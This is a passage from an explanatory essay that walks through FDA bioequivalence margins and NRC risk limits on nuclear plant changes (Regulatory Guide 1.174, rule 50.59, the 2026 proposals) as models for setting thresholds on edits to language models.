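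Someone editing a language model could also set a narrow margin for questions about drug doses and a wider one for film trivia. Widening the margin wherever the original model's answers vary would be harder to defend, because a variable drug has passed clinical trials, whereas a model that gives a different answer each time may be unreliable.

### Averages, patients and the conditions of the test

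The most persistent criticism is that the rule compares only averages. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* points out that a generic could match the original on average but vary more from pill to pill, so that a patient sometimes gets too much and sometimes too little. Some people might also absorb the generic better and others the original, with the differences cancelling out in the average.

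Around 2000 the FDA proposed replacing the comparison of averages with criteria that accounted for such variation. The drug industry's reply, *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000), called the ideas "intuitively reasonable" but found no clinical evidence to justify the extra burden. The FDA still recommends comparing averages for most drugs. For those with a narrow therapeutic index, it now recommends that each volunteer take both products twice, so that the trial can also compare the products' variability. This seems a sensible compromise, since it adds the expense of a larger trial for drugs where inconsistent pills would do the most harm.

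Another objection is that healthy volunteers may not absorb drugs as patients do. The 1988 task force replied that this matters only if illness changes the comparison between two products, and that it knew of few, if any, documented cases. It conceded that researchers had made few rigorous attempts to find them. Doctors' groups remained cautious about some drugs. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology still opposed switching epilepsy patients to generics without their doctor's approval.

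Two generics can also differ from each other by more than either differs from the original. If one delivers 10% less than the original and another 10% more, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 22% more. The FDA normally has companies test each generic against the original, so these differences don't build up from one generic to the next. If the original is no longer on sale, the agency may choose another product for comparison.

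Companies run the trials but have little room to choose a favourable analysis. The FDA's reviewers do their own statistical calculations. Companies can't drop a volunteer's results just because they look odd, and they must submit failed studies of the same formulation with an explanation. This last requirement guards against a lucky pass after repeated attempts, as does the record of failed updates to a medical AI device.

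Even a sound test covers only the conditions in which the company ran it. Davit and colleagues describe a generic form of the immune-suppressing drug cyclosporine that matched the original when people took it in water but not in apple juice. The FDA responded with a new regulation, and its 2026 guidance has a section on testing medicines in specific drinks.

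## Nuclear plants: limits on the added risk of a change

An operator who wants to change how an American nuclear plant runs can argue that the change adds very little to the chance of a serious accident. Since 1998, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined "very little" numerically in its Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current edition is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

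A nuclear plant operator might ask the NRC for permission to test certain valves less often, or to keep a backup generator out of service longer for repairs. The NRC derived its limit on the added risk of each change from a limit on deaths, whereas FDA experts chose the 20% margin for generic drugs by judgement. Several steps in the NRC's reasoning also rest on judgement, but no other regulator's rule comes closer to a threshold based on harm, which developers of edited AI models lack.

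### How engineers estimate the risk

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency by counting them. Engineers estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of power from the grid. For each one they work out which further failures would let the reactor's core, which holds the nuclear fuel, overheat and suffer damage. Then they multiply:

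$$f_{\text{sequence}} = f_{\text{start}} \times P(\text{backups fail}) \times P(\text{staff can't recover in time})$$

Suppose a plant loses grid power three times in 100 years, each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50, and staff restore power in time in nine cases out of ten. (These numbers are invented.) If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, and this sequence damages the core 1.2 times per million years of operation. But generators can also fail together, for instance because someone filled both tanks with bad fuel. If 5% of each generator's failures have such a shared cause, the figure rises to 4.1.

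The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences. The large early release frequency counts only the accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes quickly, before people nearby can take shelter or leave. Engineers state both per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. A country with 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, could expect one core damage accident per century.

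### From a safety goal to a limit on increases

In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy statement that set two safety goals for nuclear plants. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of cancer death from all other causes.

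About 500 in every million Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2,000 died of cancer. Taking 0.1% of each gives limits of 0.5 early deaths and 2 cancer deaths per million people per year.

An operator could check a plant against these limits directly, but would have to model where the wind carries the radioactive material, who is in its path and how fast they leave. The NRC accepts such calculations in principle, but in practice it uses the two accident frequencies as substitutes. It treats a plant as meeting the goal if its core damage frequency is below 100 per million reactor-years (one in 10,000) and its large early release frequency is below 10 per million (one in 100,000). These frequencies match the limits on deaths if

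$$\frac{10}{10^6} \times 5\% = \frac{0.5}{10^6} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{10^6} \times 2\% = \frac{2}{10^6}$$

The substitutes are strict enough as long as a typical neighbour has at most a 5% chance of an early death after a large early release, and at most a 2% chance of a fatal cancer after core damage.

The last step goes from a limit on the plant's total risk to a limit on each change. All the figures below are per million reactor-years.

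| Size of the increase | Core damage | Large early release | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Under 1 | Under 0.1 | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| Small | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the totals are below 100 and 10 |
| Larger | Over 10 | Over 1 | Doesn't normally consider it |

A change has to satisfy both columns. Even when a change adds very little risk, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce risk if the plant's total risk appears to be well above the limit.

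The guide gives no derivation for the size of these steps, which are a tenth and a hundredth of the limits on total risk. The limit on a change is therefore based partly on calculation from the safety goal and partly on judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A plant may add 0.1% to other risks of death | Judgement |
| At most 0.5 early deaths and 2 cancer deaths per million people | Calculated from death statistics |
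| Totals of 100 and 10 per million reactor-years | Derived from the limits on deaths, but in round numbers |
| Increases of a hundredth or a tenth of those totals | Judgement |

Choosing what to count is also a judgement. The limits on deaths leave out contaminated land and long evacuations, such as the one after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, when more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

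The NRC says it allows only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. It acknowledges that it could have let operators drop every safety measure not needed for the legal minimum of "adequate protection". Its reasons support leaving a generous gap between a plant's risk and the legal minimum, but they don't show that a single change should use up at most a tenth of the total.

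Still, the derivation gives the numbers a meaning that a p-value of 0.05 in TOFU doesn't have, so people who disagree about whether a limit is acceptable know how much risk it allows. If a neighbour's chance of a fatal cancer after core damage is 2%, an increase in core damage frequency of 1 per million reactor-years raises that person's existing risk of dying of cancer by 0.001%.

### A change that adds three in a million

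Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years. Its operator wants to allow longer repairs to one emergency generator and calculates that this would add 3 per million. These figures and the ones for large early releases are invented.

| Per million reactor-years | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in core damage frequency | 3 | 10 |
| New core damage frequency | 43 | 100 |
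| Increase in large early release frequency | 0.2 | 1 |
| New large early release frequency | 3.2 | 10 |

The increase is too big to count as very small, so the operator has to show that the plant's totals are below the limits. They are, so the NRC would consider the request.

Small differences in the facts could reverse this. If the change added 2 per million to large early releases, the NRC wouldn't normally consider it, whatever the core damage figures were. The result also depends on what the assessment covers. If the figure of 40 left out earthquakes, and they added another 60, the new total would be 103. The operator would then have to look for a way to lower the plant's risk or make a special case.

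### Why the number never decides alone

Meeting the limits is one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve "defence in depth", keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. When a change increases risk, the NRC expects the operator to describe benefits in proportion to the increase.

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that the public stays safe even if one fails. The NRC lists four: a sturdy plant in which accidents rarely start, systems that prevent core damage if one does, a containment building that holds in radioactive material, and emergency plans for people nearby. A change shouldn't seriously weaken any of these layers, even if the calculated risk hardly changes. The operator also shouldn't rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. In the generator example,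 a promise to watch the remaining generator more closely might not be enough. Operators may use risk calculations to support their case on defence in depth, but not as the only evidence, because the layers are partly meant to guard against failures that the calculations leave out.

A safety margin is the gap between what a plant's equipment has to withstand and what it can withstand. The operator must show that the changed plant still meets engineering codes and the limits in its safety analysis, with enough room for errors in the data.

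The calculations are uncertain. Operators compare the average of their estimates with the limits, whereas the FDA requires a generic's whole confidence interval to fit within its limits. Suppose the engineers' 90% range for the increase in the example runs from a fifth of their middle estimate to five times it. With a typical skewed distribution, an average of 3 per million would then leave about a 5% chance that the increase is above 9. Because the results also depend on assumptions, the NRC asks operators to try reasonable alternatives and show that the change generally stays in the same category. In the earlier calculation, the assumption about shared causes moved the result by 2.9 per million, almost as much as the whole change.

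The NRC calls its limits "indicative values only" and says the lines between categories are deliberately blurry. Its staff examine a request more closely as the results approach a line, and an operator may argue that a result just over it should still pass. But the limits are firm when an operator has permission to approve certain changes itself. If a result exceeds them, the operator must take the change to the NRC, even if it can explain the result. An AI company that approves its own edits could do the same by holding the product team to fixed limits and giving discretion only to someone independent of the team.

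After the NRC approves a change, the operator has to monitor the affected equipment and find the cause of any failures. If the analysis was uncertain, the NRC expects the operator to introduce the change gradually. The operator keeps the monitoring results at the plant for inspectors and doesn't have to send them to the NRC.

### How a series of changes adds up

An operator could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting one change into several. Four requests that each added 0.75 per million would each count as very small, but together they would add the same 3 per million as the generator change. To prevent this, the NRC expects the risk assessment to reflect earlier changes to the plant. The operator has to list any approved or pending changes that the assessment doesn't yet include, along with their calculated effects. NRC staff can then see whether the operator uses risk assessment only to justify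 increases or also to find reductions.

The limit on the total is a further protection. If a plant started at 40 per million and made ten changes that each added 6, it would reach the limit of 100. Its calculated risk would have more than doubled, and the guide sets no separate limit on the combined increase. But the total can't keep drifting upwards, as a medical device's error rate could if its maker compared each update only with the previous one.

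Operators may also combine several changes in one request, so that an improvement in one place offsets a loss in another, but the NRC restricts such trades. An operator shouldn't accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes, even if the total risk falls. The changes should generally be related, and none should turn a minor source of risk into a major one. Someone who edits a language model could use a similar rule to stop a gain on trivia questions from offsetting a loss on medical questions.

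### What the models leave out

The standing objection to these limits is that a risk assessment includes only failures that someone thought of and knew how to model. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once, and three reactor cores melted. An assessment that treated those generators as independent, or left out a wave of that height, would have greatly understated the risk.

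The NRC concedes that the size of an unanalysed risk is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. One of its examples is organisational performance, since no accepted method exists for calculating how a plant's management affects its risk. A badly run plant could therefore have nearly the same calculated risk as a well-run one with the same equipment.

The best reply is that a limit on increases needs less than a full account of the plant's risk. Split the increase into a part from failures in the model and a part from failures outside it:

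$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{modelled}} + \Delta_{\text{omitted}}$$

If a change has no effect on the omitted failures, the calculated increase in risk can be right even though the plant's total is wrong. The NRC therefore suggests designing changes so that they don't affect the kinds of event missing from the analysis. This works well for a change to one pump, but badly for a cut in maintenance staff, which could make many kinds of failure more likely, including some that nobody has listed. It also doesn't help with the limit on the plant's total risk, because that total depends on the omitted failures whatever the change is.

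Edits to language models are closer to the staffing cut, because their side effects often turn up in places nobody thought to test.

### Changes that need no prior approval

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that an operator has to submit to the NRC. Operators make many other changes without NRC approval under federal rule 50.59. The rule lists eight criteria, and a change that meets any of them needs approval first. Two of the criteria are a "more than minimal increase" in how often an accident happens and in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction. Others cover new kinds of accident and new methods of calculation.

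Before 1999, any possible increase in the probability of an accident was enough to require approval, and operators applied the criteria inconsistently. The NRC then adopted the word "minimal" but left its meaning to be explained in guidance. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wrote that guidance, NEI 96-07, and the NRC endorsed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) still describes it as the guidance for applying the rule to the reactors now in operation.

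Under NEI 96-07, operators may rely largely on engineering judgement. A change may increase the frequency of an accident if the increase is so small or uncertain that there is no clear upward trend. If the likelihood of an equipment malfunction has been calculated, a change may at most double it. A change may also raise the radiation dose that people could receive after an accident, by at most a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. If the calculated dose is 15 units and the limit is 25, one change may add at most 1 unit.

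The next change could then add only 0.9 units, since the gap would have shrunk to 9. After k changes of the largest permitted size, the share of the original gap that remains is

$$0.9^k$$

Ten such changes would use up about 65% of the gap, but no number of them would take the dose over the limit. An AI developer could use the same rule for small edits, if there were a worst acceptable score to measure the gap from.

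The operator decides whether an increase is minimal, and NRC inspectors can check its evaluation afterwards. Under the FDA's plans for medical AI, the maker also tests its own updates, but it first agrees with the agency on specific criteria for its product.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise all its regulations. The order called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". In July 2026 the NRC responded with a package of proposed rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

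The NRC applies the order's phrase mainly to the separate question of how to use an event's frequency to decide whether a plant's safety systems must be designed to cope with it. Another part of the package would change rule 50.59 to let operators use calculated changes in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases to show that an increase in accidents or equipment malfunctions is no more than minimal. The NRC didn't allow this when it adopted the present wording in 1999, but it recognised that it might one day.

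To use the new option, a plant would need a risk assessment that fully covers the change, and the NRC would need to have accepted that assessment for an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and meet the rule's other criteria. In explaining the proposal, the NRC gives no number for "minimal". It writes that a "very small" calculated increase could reasonably pass, and leaves the details to draft guidance. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC uses "very small" for an increase of less than 1 per million reactor-years. If the final guidance adopts that figure, the generator change that adds 3 per million would still need approval.

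Other changes that need approval under the existing guidance might not need it under the new measure. Suppose a backup pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and these failures contribute 0.1 per million reactor-years to the plant's core damage frequency. The operator wants to test the pump less often and expects it to fail once in 250 attempts as a result. Under the existing guidance, the change needs approval because a malfunction becomes four times as likely. But the pump's contribution to core damage frequency rises by only 0.3 per million, from 0.1 to 0.4, which is well below a limit of 1.

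The NRC would also let operators change some calculation methods without approval. At present, an operator who modifies a method usually needs approval unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve a company's programme for checking its models, and the company could then adopt new methods that passed those checks. The NRC cites the FDA, which has issued guidance on assessing the credibility of models in this way. Better computers make the idea attractive, but a new method can make a plant look safer when the plant hasn't changed. NRC staff warned in 1997 that operators shouldn't judge a change by comparing results from two different methods.

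In June the NRC (2026) issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which offers new types of reactor an alternative to the criteria in 50.59. The guide endorses a further method by the Nuclear Energy Institute, for plants whose original licences rest on a newer, risk-based approach. An operator must request an exemption from parts of the existing rule to use it.

### The comments and the present status

The public had 45 days to comment on the package. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, asked for 30 more in its *Request for an Extension of Comment Period* (2026), noting that the document was 507 pages long. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of eleven states wrote that the NRC had refused every such request, although it had allowed 120 days for a shorter proposal in 2024. They asked the NRC to withdraw the package, objecting among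 other things to a new definition of "construction" that would let companies build more of a plant before any review. Illinois, which generates more nuclear power than any other state, wrote that it supports modernisation but that this must not weaken independent oversight.

The Alliance was more favourable and saw many potential benefits in the NRC's proposals, but it wanted the agency to check that they would work together as a system. According to McGuire's summary of its comment on this package, the Alliance also insisted that "guardrails remain" to protect health and the environment.

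The changes to 50.59 don't appear to have become final by early December 2026. In October the NRC completed a different rule, on reusing government test data in licence applications. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that it was the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the overhaul to continue "well into next year".

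### Better evidence or a looser rule

The NRC presents the change to 50.59 as a way to get better evidence. A risk assessment covers the whole plant and can reveal weaknesses that an engineer studying one system at a time would miss. It would also give operators a common scale for deciding what is minimal, and free NRC staff from reviewing changes that hardly affect safety, like the one to the pump. The agency has used such assessments for decades in its rules on maintenance and fire protection. Its 1995 policy already called for using them to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" and to support extra requirements where appropriate.

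One reason to see pressure to loosen the rules is that the order tells the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for when it may demand changes to a reactor under construction. The administration also wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. The NRC is choosing its thresholds under instructions to speed up approvals, though this doesn't show that the change to 50.59 is unsafe.

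The design of the new option is stronger evidence of loosening. It would be voluntary, so operators could still use the present approach. Suppose a change makes an important pump 50% more likely to fail and adds 5 per million to the core damage frequency. The change might need prior approval under the new measure, but the operator could use the older guidance, which allows the likelihood of a malfunction to double. Operators will tend to pick the test that the change passes, so the option can only increase the number of changes that need no prior approval.

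That could still be reasonable if the added changes are all like the one to the backup pump. The NRC could make this more likely by requiring operators who have a suitable risk assessment to report its result for every change, whichever test they use. Inspectors could then find changes that pass on engineering judgement but add a lot of risk, and the same assessment would sometimes lead to a stricter decision.
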